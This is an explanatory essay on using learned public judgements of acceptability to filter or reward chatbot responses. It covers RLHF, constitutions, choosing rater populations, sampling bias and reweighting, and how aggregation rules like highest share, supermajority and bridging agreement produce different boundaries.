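# Learned public consensus as a filter or reward for what AI systems say

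## What a consensus region is and how it could steer a model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in response to a prompt. On matters where people disagree, such as religion, family duty or what counts as an offensive joke, the developers and the people they hire to rate responses mostly decide which responses the model may give. Some researchers propose asking many members of the public which responses are acceptable and learning the boundary of acceptable expression from their answers. Developers could then use that boundary either to block responses that fall outside it or to reward the model during training for staying inside it.

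### Training a model on judgements

A newly built language model only continues text. It has learned from a huge body of writing which words tend to follow which, and it will reproduce the harmful and biased patterns in that writing, as Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to increase a numerical reward. Nobody knows how to write a formula that gives good conversation a high number, but people can say which of two responses they prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes RLHF as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference.

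OpenAI's InstructGPT made the recipe widely known. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers built it from the older model GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good responses to a set of prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote new responses, the reward model gave each one a score (the reward signal), and the training algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so that training for reward does not damage the abilities the model already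 had.

It worked well enough that the contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But the model had learned to score well on a prediction of what a few dozen people would like. Ouyang and colleagues said that the procedure fitted the model to the preferences of its labelers and researchers, and they claimed no broader notion of human values. This matters because people's preferences differ a good deal. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a study of 15,000 people in five countries whose preferences varied substantially more than the responses of the language models in the comparison.

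Human ratings are also slow and expensive to collect. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the developer Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced many of them with ratings from another AI system, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. The model used these principles to criticise and revise its own harmful responses, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. The model then produced pairs of responses to harmful prompts. An AI judge, meaning a language model that scores or ranks another model's output against written instructions, picked the better response in each pair according to a principle from the list. The researchers used the judge's choices to train a reward model, just as the contractors' choices had been used. They still used human labels for helpfulness, and used AI labels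 only for harmlessness.

AI judges have since become common. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the judge receives Anthropic's full published constitution for its model Claude and picks the best of several candidate responses. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that human evaluators saw no significant difference between reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and from human feedback (RLHF) on summaries and helpful dialogue, and rated RLAIF higher on harmlessness. It also lists as a key concern that the judge may amplify its own biases.

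A constitution is attractive as a public boundary because people can read it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles far more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. But Bai and colleagues said they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the selection.

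### Filter and reward

A developer who has some measure of acceptable output can use it as a filter or as a reward. A filter checks each response after the model has written it, and blocks or replaces those that fall outside the boundary. It doesn't change the model, so the old outputs return if the filter is removed. A reward is applied during training and does change the model. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) proposes both uses for a score derived from public input. The score could be used to restrict outputs that fall below a threshold, or to supply data for further training.

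An early experiment, *ZYN* (2023), shows that a reward can push the opinions a model expresses in either direction. The reward came from a judge model's answer to a single yes/no question about each output, "Is the AI against guns?" Before training, the model had no clear lean on gun ownership. One version was then rewarded for a yes and another for a no. After training, the judge's average probability that an output opposed guns was 0.72 for the first version and 0.14 for the second. Whoever chose the question and the sign of the reward decided which opinion the model was trained to express, which is why it matters so much where a public boundary comes from and exactly what it measures.

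### The region and the share

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should move her ageing father into a care home. One response recommends the home because trained staff will look after him better than she can. Another says a daughter should take her father in. A third covers the money, his health and his wishes, and leaves the decision to her. A fourth says he has had his life and she should stop wasting hers on him.

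People disagree about the first two, sometimes bitterly. Many people who would never give the first piece of advice themselves would still say that a chatbot may give it, but far fewer would say the same of the fourth. The proposal collects these judgements about what a chatbot may say. Someone can judge that a chatbot may say something without agreeing with it or preferring it to other responses.

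The notation is simple, and Chua, Lee and colleagues set it out in *Hidden Consensus* (2026). Let x stand for the prompt and y for a response. Each person i gives a mark uᵢ(x,y), which is 1 if that person judges y acceptable as a response to x and 0 if not. The acceptability share is the mean of the marks over the n people asked:

A(x,y) = [u₁(x,y) + u₂(x,y) + … + uₙ(x,y)] / n

Someone then fixes a threshold t, such as two-thirds. The consensus region for the prompt is the set of all responses whose share reaches it:

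C(x) = { y : A(x,y) ≥ t }

Each person marks each response separately, so one person can accept several responses or none. Each prompt has its own region, so a response may be inside the region for one question and outside it for another. Raising t can only shrink the region, and a strict enough threshold may leave it empty, in which case a filter would block every response. The word "consensus" slightly overstates the agreement required, because with t at one half, a region can contain two responses that have no supporters in common.

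Training usually has a narrower target, which Chua and colleagues describe as the single response with the highest share, written arg max A(x,y). Their example is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. If a few more raters favour 1957, it becomes the target and 1963 drops out of training, just as a wrong answer would. The top score alone doesn't show whether 1963 was a defensible answer or a wrong one. A region with a moderate threshold could keep both years. For the woman with the ageing father, the usual target would be whichever response the most people accept, perhaps the careful third one, while a region might well include the first three.

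To see how often this matters, Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysians judge three responses to each of 107 prompts based on local online discussions, with three participants judging each set. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. When only the winning response was counted, the response in position A won on 57 prompts and the one in position C on 14. When every response with at least two-thirds acceptance was counted, A qualified on 79 prompts and C on 73, so most of the apparent gap came from counting only winners.

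The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted about 65% of all the responses they saw, and if every mark had been an independent draw at that rate, roughly 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with two-thirds support. With three raters there are also many ties for first place, and the tie-breaking rule may account for part of A's lead. The study does show that people often accept more than one response when the form lets them, which a forced choice would have hidden. But three marks per response are too few to locate a stable boundary.

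### The Overton window

The social idea behind a consensus region is the Overton window, which Joseph Overton developed in the 1990s at the Mackinac Center, a policy institute in Michigan. Prospective donors wondered why they should fund an organisation that couldn't pass laws, and he replied that politicians can only pass what falls within a narrow range the public will tolerate. He called this range "the window of political possibilities", and his colleagues gave it his name after he died in 2003. The term has since spread beyond policy and now commonly means the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable to voice at a given time. That range changes over time. For example, the United States once banned the sale of alcohol by federal law, but virtually no American politician would propose that today.

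In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) applied the term "Overton window" to language models. They define the window for a question as the set of all reasonable answers to it. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". To find the window, they suggest surveying a population, grouping the answers, and then polling people on which answers are reasonable, with a minimum threshold of support. The result is very close to a consensus region, except that an answer can also qualify through evidence. The model would also use it differently. Sorensen and colleagues want the model to present the whole window, which they call Overton pluralism, whereas a filter only keeps the model's answers inside the region.

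Evidence adds something to the original idea, because a window of tolerance has no built-in connection to truth. The Mackinac Center concedes that inaccurate or deceptive information can shift the original Overton window as easily as facts can. Its example is the false belief that weapons of mass destruction would be found in Iraq, which contributed to support for the war. Its staff also often point out that many good ideas are unpopular. The acceptability share has the same weaknesses. If most people hold a mistaken belief, a response repeating it will probably score well, and a correct but unwelcome response may not. The window can also change over time. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as W(t), where t is time. A region learned from last year's marks records what people tolerated then, which may differ from what they tolerate now.

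### From a population to a model's output

Using public opinion to steer a chatbot's responses requires someone to choose a population, a question, an aggregation rule, an AI judge, and a filter or reward. For this reason, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control of AI depends on who takes part at which stage and how their input turns into influence, as well as on gathering feedback.

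1. The population is the set of people whose marks count. It could be a developer's contractors, the adults of a country or the members of one online forum. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes panels drawn by lot under demographic quotas, and admits that such quotas are imperfect proxies for people's values.
2. The question fixes what a mark means. Coyne contrasts "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", which asks for a report about others, with asking whether the system should be able to produce the output at all, which hands the respondent part of the decision.
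3. The aggregation rule turns many marks into one verdict. A simple threshold on the share is the plainest rule, and others require support within each of several groups. The developer must also decide whether to pass on a bare yes or no or the share itself.
4. The AI judge is there because nobody can poll the public about every new response. It has to extend a finite stock of human marks to text that no participant has seen, working from written principles, from examples, or from the marks as training data. The instruction also has to fit the purpose: a judge that names the best of several candidates, as in *From Constitutions to Control*, gives no verdict on whether the others were acceptable.
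5. Last comes the choice between filter and reward. With a reward, the developer must decide whether everything inside the region earns the same or whether a higher share earns more, and the second option pulls the model back towards the single most accepted response.

Konya and colleagues built most of such a chain for conversations about mental health. Around 600 people representative of the US public helped to form and vote on objectives for the model's behaviour, seven mental health experts wrote rules likely to achieve those objectives, and the language model GPT-4o graded responses against the rules. On a test set of 65 responses, the grades correlated closely with the experts' own assessments (0.84, where 1 is a perfect match). Konya and colleagues did not use the grades to filter a live model's responses or to train a model. The public approved objectives such as a good outcome for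 the user but did not rate individual responses, so the link between the objectives and the text of a response came from the experts.

"Consensus region" describes several separate proposals and is not the name of an established method. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) infer a community's region from the posts it answers, votes up and doesn't remove, rather than by asking members. They then train a model towards the areas where such posts cluster. On pairs of Reddit responses, their measure picked the one members had voted for between 57% and 72% of the time, depending on the community, compared with 50% for guessing. They warn that this kind of acceptance reflects the values of those most able or willing to take part, and should not be taken as endorsement or consent.

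*GrowLoop* (2026) uses a panel of experts to draw its boundary for testing conversational systems. A system must match the experts where they agree, but need only stay within the range of reasonable opinion where they differ. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also sets a threshold on human agreement, but uses it to choose scenarios for comparing models with people, and involves no training. Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which Anthropic took part, let members of the public suggest principles for a constitution and vote on those rather than on responses. All of these are still some way from use in everyday products. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers several attempts at public input, finds clear evidence that the major developers have explored the approach but little sign that they have meaningfully adopted it.

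## Choosing the people whose judgements count

An acceptability share is measured within a particular group, and a response can pass in one group and fail in another. For the woman asking about her father, the group might be a few dozen contractors, the adults of her country, other users of the chatbot, or people who work in care homes. Each choice rests on a different idea of who is entitled to judge. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population should be for a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT. They list this as a limitation of matching a model's answers to a population's, and they leave the question open.

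### Who could be asked

Developers usually use paid annotators, mostly because they can train them, check that they are paying attention and discard careless work. But being hired doesn't entitle annotators to set a boundary for other people based on their own taste, and if they follow the developer's instructions, they are applying the developer's boundary. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that ratings from a few thousand people shape models that serve billions, and that the raters are predominantly English-speaking, Western and educated.

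Polling a representative sample of one country is based on the democratic principle that everyone governed by a rule should have a say in it. This suits a rule that applies only within that country, such as a national broadcasting code. But developers usually sell a chatbot in many countries, and a developer that polls only Americans applies American norms to its users in Kenya.

When a sample covers many countries, the principle becomes that everyone affected should count, and someone has to decide how much weight each country gets. If every person in the world has equal weight, India and China dominate the result, and if every country has equal weight, one Icelander counts for several thousand Indians. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, took a middle course when they collected ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They drew samples of 300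 each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, so these two countries still supplied about 40% of the participants. For the rest of the world they ran 33 national studies, with quotas that gave each region similar numbers.

A product's users have a different claim, because they know the product and live with many of its effects. But the advice the woman gets also affects her father, who may never have used a chatbot. Users can also want things that harm them. Kirk and colleagues cite participants who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this does harm.

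Domain experts qualify because they know things that other people don't. The mental health experts in Konya and colleagues' project could judge which rules were likely to help a distressed user, and a survey of the public would have been a poor way to find out. Expert knowledge doesn't settle disputes about values. A specialist in dementia can predict how the father would fare in a care home but has no special knowledge of what his daughter owes him. Sorensen and colleagues add that expert judgements are difficult to collect on a large scale.

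Gârbacea would rather avoid the choice by fitting the model to each user. She argues that a reward averaged over everyone suits a hypothetical average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training favours directness and serves the 40% badly. Her argument is persuasive for matters of style, but she also wants safety limits that apply to every user. Someone has to set those limits, so developers would still have to choose whom to ask about the most disputed responses.

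### The groups a response is about

It seems natural to ask Muslims whether a chatbot may tell a joke about Muslims, on the principle that the people most exposed to a harm are best placed to recognise it.

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, measured how much difference this makes. They took 2,520 machine-written posts about eight groups, including women, Muslims, Black people and LGBTQ+ people, and made 4,302 more versions by placing posts in invented conversations. Each post received three ratings from members of the group it was about and three from outsiders, all living in the United States. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often than members did, especially posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. But for posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters saw.

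A boundary drawn by outsiders can therefore be too strict as well as too lax. It could block things a group finds harmless, such as an insult its members have reclaimed. Suvarna and colleagues conclude that members' ratings should be the gold standard.

This has two difficulties. First, raters didn't agree much with one another. Across the eight sets of posts, agreement ranged from 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With only three raters per panel, two panels from the same group would also have disagreed fairly often, so group membership probably doesn't account for all of the 27.5%. Second, it is hard to say which group a response is about. One post claims that women should not wear a hijab because it is a symbol of oppression. Suvarna and colleagues classify it as being about Muslims, though it is just as much about women.

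Ratings also vary with raters' beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online experiments in which conservatives, and people whose questionnaire answers showed more racist beliefs, tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black posts than other participants did. They also tended to see more of it in posts written in the dialect known as African American English. A panel with the right mix of ages and ethnicities could therefore still draw a skewed boundary if its members' beliefs were unusual.

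Researchers disagree about how much a rater's demographic group predicts their judgements. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed several existing collections of ratings of harmful language, using a statistical model that gave each rater a personal baseline of strictness. In two of the collections, one on hate speech and one on offensiveness, no rater characteristic had a dependable effect by itself, but some mattered in combination with the text. In the offensiveness ratings, hateful words made more difference to older raters than to younger ones. The method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it can't rule out modest differences between groups. Still, the results suggest that earlier studies may have mistaken some individual differences for group differences. The paper also found that raters' attitudes played a strong role overall, and that the patterns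 varied considerably between collections.

### Reddit votes as a population

Members of an online platform routinely judge one another's posts, and a developer can collect those judgements without asking anyone. The justification would be that a community makes its own norms and its votes reveal them.

Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, built a reward in this way from about 400,000 comments in 14,000 communities on Reddit, a discussion site where readers vote comments up or down. They labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to. A small model learned to predict these labels from the conversation, and was right about 71% of the time on comments it had not seen. Scott and Roberts then used its predictions as the reward for six language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on ordinary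 chatbot conversations and another on Reddit threads.

The people who cast those votes never agreed to set norms for a chatbot. Many were probably voting for what amused them. A dull but harmless comment that readers scroll past gets a low score, just as an offensive one might. The reward therefore measures a comment's popularity among people who vote, which is very different from the share of people who would accept it.

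After training on ordinary conversations, five of the six models became less toxic and all six improved a little at recognising humour. All six also did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Since these versions had never trained on Reddit text, Scott and Roberts conclude that the votes themselves reward something other than accuracy. Three of the models, all from the Pythia family, scored better on the test after training on Reddit threads than they had before, although Scott and Roberts describe the loss as consistent across all conditions.

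Scott and Roberts also tried telling the reward model which community each comment appeared in and when it was posted. Its predictions improved by 3–4%, but it became less useful for training. The Falcon 1B model scored 0.058 for toxicity before training, 0.041 after training with the original reward model and 0.100 after training with the expanded one, which also made it more inclined to agree with whatever the user believed. Scott and Roberts attribute this to the reward model learning shortcuts, since the place and time of a post help predict votes but don't show how to talk to people. They warn that such platform habits can dominate the signal. They tested this on only two small models, and the other model's results were mixed.

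Removing information about which community a comment appeared in is awkward for a consensus region, because we need it to tell whose norms the comment met. Without it, the reward blends 14,000 communities with different rules into a single public that nobody belongs to. Gerard and Volkova do model communities separately, but their measure counts which posts stay up, so moderators have far more influence than ordinary members.

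### What different raters do to a model

Kirk and colleagues had their participants hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023 to see whether the choice of people changes which model looks best. They asked for some of these to be about the participants' values and some about controversial subjects. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, received replies from up to four models and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models are long out of date, so their ranking no longer matters, but researchers still use the ratings. *PRISM-X* (2026), for instance, uses them in experiments on fitting models to individual users.

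The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only participants in the United States were counted, Llama 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. The order of the top ten also changed with random samples of 100 people, so the exact number of places means little. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse than they had on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. Some of that gap may be due to subject matter, because the Arena's visitors ask more about coding and practical tasks.

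Kirk and colleagues then simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody to use. In the US sample, panels of 100 men chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white participants chose models that the whole sample rated higher on average than those chosen by mixed panels, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the model that participants chose most often was the favourite only 45% of the time it appeared among the four.

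Training a model on one group's ratings is a more direct test than choosing among finished models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). The responses came from a model without safety filtering, and some were vicious. Men rated them 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27.9% higher than liberals did for sensitivity, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did for emotional awareness. These percentages come from a regression on a five-step scale, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, and the gaps on the scale itself would be smaller.

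Ali and colleagues then trained seven models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic output than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', as did models trained on white participants' ratings compared with those trained on Black participants'. The differences were small, about 3 to 5 percentage points, but fairly consistent. They show that a model can pick up its raters' leanings even when the prompts and responses are the same.

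These results don't show that one group has better judgement. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the outputs, and Ali and colleagues found that experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time. If Black participants and the experts mean different things by emotional awareness, a model that correctly learned the Black participants' standard would lose points for it.

The handling of disagreement made a larger difference than the identity of the raters. Ali and colleagues trained on the same toxicity ratings in five ways and measured how far toxicity fell compared with an untrained model:

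| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues read this as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. The amount of data also played a part, because raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses, so the rule that required full agreement must have thrown most of them away. But that can't easily explain why averages did so much better than majority ratings, since both give at most one rating per response. Unlike a majority rating, an average keeps some trace of the minority. A yes/no scale also lost information. It reduced toxicity by 0.198, compared with 0.242 for the five-step scale. Consensus regions normally start from yes/no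 marks, so they may lose information in the same way. However, reducing toxicity is a narrower aim than matching a public's boundary, and a public might well accept some responses that score as toxic.

### How a sample goes wrong

A study's sample can differ from the population it was meant to represent. PRISM, *ModelCitizens* and Ali and colleagues' study all recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, so any peculiarity of its members could affect all three. PRISM also required English, so it reached many countries but only the English speakers in them. A Brazilian who answers surveys in English may be more like a British participant than like most Brazilians. In addition, 84% of PRISM's participants had already used language models in some form.

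Older people were also scarce in Ali and colleagues' sample. Only 46 of the 1,095 participants (4%) were over 60, while 44% were between 18 and 30. A panel like that could judge the advice about the care home with hardly anyone from the father's generation. Quality checks also shaped the sample by removing about a quarter of those first recruited, who had failed attention checks, finished too quickly or given suspiciously uniform answers.

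A sample with sensible quotas can still include too few members of a group to estimate that group's views. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) describes a US panel of 262 people who rated online comments for offensiveness, 65 of whom were non-white. If all 65 had judged the same comment, an estimated share near one half would have had a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. But each comment had only about nine raters, so around two were non-white on average. Two people are too few to estimate what share of a minority finds a single response acceptable, and "non-white" already combines groups with little in common.

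A national figure may also hide opposing majorities within a country. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Merdeka Center, a polling organisation, that asked young Malaysians about the privileges Malaysia gives to Malays and other indigenous groups. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% wanted equal treatment for everyone. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia, the part of the country on Borneo, wanted equal treatment.

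Reweighting is the standard repair for a sample with the wrong proportions. Each person's mark is multiplied by a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Suppose a group makes up 25% of the population but only 5 of 100 participants. To bring the group up to a quarter of the total, each of the five gets a weight of 5, and each of the others a weight of about 0.79. This weighting makes the average less precise. Statisticians estimate the effective size of a weighted sample as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here the 100 participants give an average roughly as precise as one from 54 people in a properly balanced sample. If one of the five has unusual views, those views also count as the views of 5% of the public.

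Reweighting also assumes that the five resemble the members of their group who didn't take part. This is doubtful if the others don't speak the survey's language or never go online. No weight can represent a group with nobody in the sample. Researchers can only weight on traits they have measured and whose true proportions they know. Censuses record age and sex, but not the racial attitudes that changed ratings in *Annotators with Attitudes*. Perfect weights would have made the Malaysian average more accurate, but they wouldn't have shown the division behind it or settled whether young Malaysians were the right people to ask.

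### Agreement across countries

A developer with users worldwide might hope for a boundary that everyone accepts, and people do agree on some broad aims. Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread. In short descriptions of their own principles, participants often mentioned honesty, hard work and empathy.

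Participants did not agree on every abstract question. When asked whether it mattered that a model should reflect their own values, they gave an average score of 54, with answers spread widely on both sides. The importance they gave to a quality beforehand was also only weakly related to how they later judged a model on it in actual conversations. Kirk and colleagues also found 14 people, seven religious and seven not, who had all in effect asked a model whether God exists. Even in clusters like this, where the question was the same, people's preferences still differed.

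Ali and colleagues' raters had more in common than PRISM's participants, since they lived in two wealthy Western countries and all received the same written definition of toxicity. They still disagreed in their ratings of about 85% of the responses. That figure overstates the conflict because it counts a 4 and a 5 as disagreement, even though raters giving those scores might both find the response unacceptable. Even so, sharing a definition of toxicity left raters plenty of room to disagree about examples.

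A direct test of a global boundary would ask people in many countries to mark the same contested statements as acceptable or not. Neither project did this. PRISM's participants mostly judged answers to their own questions, and Ali and colleagues covered only two countries. The evidence so far is consistent with people worldwide agreeing on truthfulness and helpfulness in general, but much less on particular responses about religion, gender or politics. Drawing a separate boundary for each country would not remove that disagreement. Ali and colleagues included country in their analysis, but the significant differences in their main results were between groups living in the same countries: men and women, liberals and conservatives, Black and white participants, and older and younger people.

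## Asking for judgements and combining them into a boundary

Once a developer has decided whose judgements count, it has to choose what to ask raters and how to combine their answers. Either choice can move the boundary a long way, even if nobody's views change. Suppose a rater sees two replies to the woman with the ageing father, one recommending a care home and one telling her to take him in. If the rater only has to pick the better reply, the developer can't tell whether they find both acceptable or neither. Asking the rater to judge each reply separately provides that information, which the developer can use to define a range of acceptable replies.

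### What a forced choice hides

Reward models usually learn from forced choices. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, describe the standard method, which gives each response y a reward r(y) and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring y to another response z is:

P(y over z) = e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(z))

The wider the gap between the two rewards, the closer this gets to certainty. The training algorithm pools everyone's choices and finds the rewards that fit them best. Kim and colleagues prove that these rewards put the responses in the same order as the Borda count. In this voting method, each voter gives a response one point for every rival they rank below it.

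This can give odd results. Suppose 60 people rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z and 40 people rank them Y, Z, X. X earns 120 points, Y earns 140 and Z earns 40. Training would favour Y, although 60 of the 100 people prefer X to Y. Without Z, X would have won by 60 to 40.

A tiny majority can also determine which response a model gives. If 50.1% of people prefer one of two responses, a model trained only to maximise reward will always give that one, and it will switch to always giving the other if a few people change their minds. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model should reduce this effect in practice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) objects that the method treats conflicting preferences as noisy readings of a single truth. This makes sense when people disagree about whether a summary is accurate, but much less sense when they disagree about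 what a daughter owes her father.

Forced choices don't even show how many people put each response first. If half the raters rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X, every pair ties. The same happens if the two halves rank them Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y, although Y is now the favourite of half the raters instead of none. Kim and colleagues instead estimate the largest share of people who could have put each response first, which can't exceed the lowest share who preferred it to any single rival. They then train the model to give each response with a probability proportional to that estimate.

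Kim and colleagues tried this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The standard method recommended films that people preferred to a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but it gave some people's favourite films no chance of being recommended. The proportional method lowered the 78% to 60%, but every film's chance of being recommended was at least about 49% of its share of first choices. They also prove that no method can guarantee every group any such minimum and still always choose a response that beats each rival in a majority vote.

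A proportional rule is fairer to minorities, but it doesn't draw a boundary. A response that 5% of people like best would still appear some of the time, even if the other 95% found it intolerable. A developer has to ask people what they could accept to find out which responses they consider intolerable.

### Separate marks and what they show

Chua and colleagues asked that question in their Malaysian study, and a short calculation shows why their figure of 79% is so close to chance. Participants gave 963 marks, of which 625 (64.9%) were acceptances. If every mark were an independent draw at that rate, the chance that at least two of three participants would accept a given response is:

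3 × 0.649² × 0.351 + 0.649³ = 0.717

The chance that at least two of the three responses would clear that bar is then:

3 × 0.717² × 0.283 + 0.717³ = 0.805

That predicts 86 prompts, and Chua and colleagues found 85. They also tried a stricter test, counting the prompts on which at least two responses had the support of all three participants. They found 23, and about 20 would be expected if the marks were independent.

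The number of responses that each participant accepted for a prompt fits the same pattern, with one small exception:

| Responses accepted by a participant | Times observed | Times expected from independent marks |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 85 | 88 |
| Two | 140 | 142 |
| One | 90 | 77 |
| None | 6 | 14 |

Participants rejected all three responses less often, and accepted exactly one of them more often, than they would have if they had judged each response independently. The gap is small, but it may mean that people who saw three responses side by side felt they should accept at least one. If so, they were partly comparing the responses, and might have accepted a poor one because the other two were worse.

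Chua and colleagues believe that people accept several responses because each makes sense within a different cultural frame. Their best evidence is the reasons participants wrote down. On a prompt about a village proverb, for example, all three participants accepted a response that gave practical advice, and two of them also accepted one that read the proverb as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. But Chua and colleagues present only four such prompts, as illustrations. The Malaysians in this small group accepted most of the responses they saw, but the counts would look much the same if cultural frames had nothing to do with it. The counts don't disprove the theory either, because moderate agreement among participants would hardly change them. A better test would give each response to a few dozen people from each community and check whether members of the same community accept the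 same ones.

The instructions were also ambiguous. Participants were asked in the introduction whether each response was "acceptable to you", but on the rating form whether it was acceptable "in the Malaysian context". Someone with unusual opinions could reasonably answer yes to one question and no to the other.

Small changes in wording can change how much people agree. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) asked people about AI responses on political issues using several statements. People agreed more readily that "This AI response is fair" than that "I can trust this AI". The responses ranked in broadly the same order under every wording, so the choice of wording should matter little to a method that only needs the best response. A region also depends on the level of agreement, so a developer could shrink it by asking about trust instead of fairness while keeping the same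 two-thirds threshold.

### Five rules and four responses

A rule for combining marks has to settle whether to count everyone together or group by group. Suppose the population consists of groups, where group g makes up a fraction w(g) of the total and a fraction s(g) of its members accept a particular response. The overall acceptability share is the weighted sum of the group shares:

S = w(1)s(1) + w(2)s(2) + … + w(k)s(k)

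Five common rules use these numbers differently:

- Highest share: choose the response with the largest S.
- Simple majority: admit every response with S above 1/2.
- Supermajority: admit every response with S of at least some higher threshold, such as 2/3.
- Bridging agreement: admit every response whose lowest s(g) reaches a threshold, so that every group has to support it.
- Majority of any group: admit every response whose highest s(g) is above 1/2, so that one group's support is enough.

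Imagine four replies to the woman with the ageing father. R1 is the careful one that leaves the decision to her. R2 recommends the care home. R3 says a daughter should take her father in. R4 says that God forbids leaving a parent to strangers. The country has three groups, A, B and C, and they accept the replies at these rates:

| Reply | Group A (60% of people) | Group B (30%) | Group C (10%) | Overall share |
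|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| R2 | 95% | 40% | 30% | 72% |
| R3 | 35% | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| R4 | 20% | 30% | 95% | 30.5% |

The five rules draw four different regions and choose one winner from the same opinions:

| Rule | Replies it admits |
|---|---|
| Highest share | R2 |
| Simple majority | R1, R2, R3 |
| Supermajority of 2/3 | R1, R2 |
| Bridging agreement of 2/3 | R1 |
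| Majority of any group | R1, R2, R3, R4 |

R2 has the highest share because group A is large and likes it very much. Most of B and C reject it, but together they are too small to outweigh A. R1 loses by two points, although it is the only reply that most people in every group accept.

Now suppose A and B swap sizes, so that A makes up 30% of the country and B 60%, while everyone's opinions stay the same. The overall shares become 70% for R1, 55.5% for R2, 70.5% for R3 and 33.5% for R4. R3 now comes first, so a model trained on the highest share would tell the woman to take her father in instead of recommending the care home. A two-thirds supermajority would admit R1 and R3 instead of R1 and R2. A simple majority would admit the same three replies as before. The two rules that apply to each group separately would also give the same results, because they don't depend on the groups' sizes.

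### How groups change the boundary

Bridging agreement ignores group size, which protects small groups but also gives every group a veto. If acceptance of R1 in group C fell from 70% to 40%, overall acceptance would still be 67%, but the region would be empty and a filter would block all four replies. Even a group that objects to any reply treating another group as equals has this veto.

The majority-of-any-group rule instead admits a response if most members of any one group find it acceptable. It admits R4 because of the judgements of a tenth of the population, and it would admit abuse of group A if most of C found the abuse acceptable. Of the five rules, this is the closest to what Chua and colleagues want to preserve. They define a response as valid if it is acceptable within a legitimate cultural, historical or regional frame, however few people favour it. Counting marks cannot establish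 whether a frame is legitimate.

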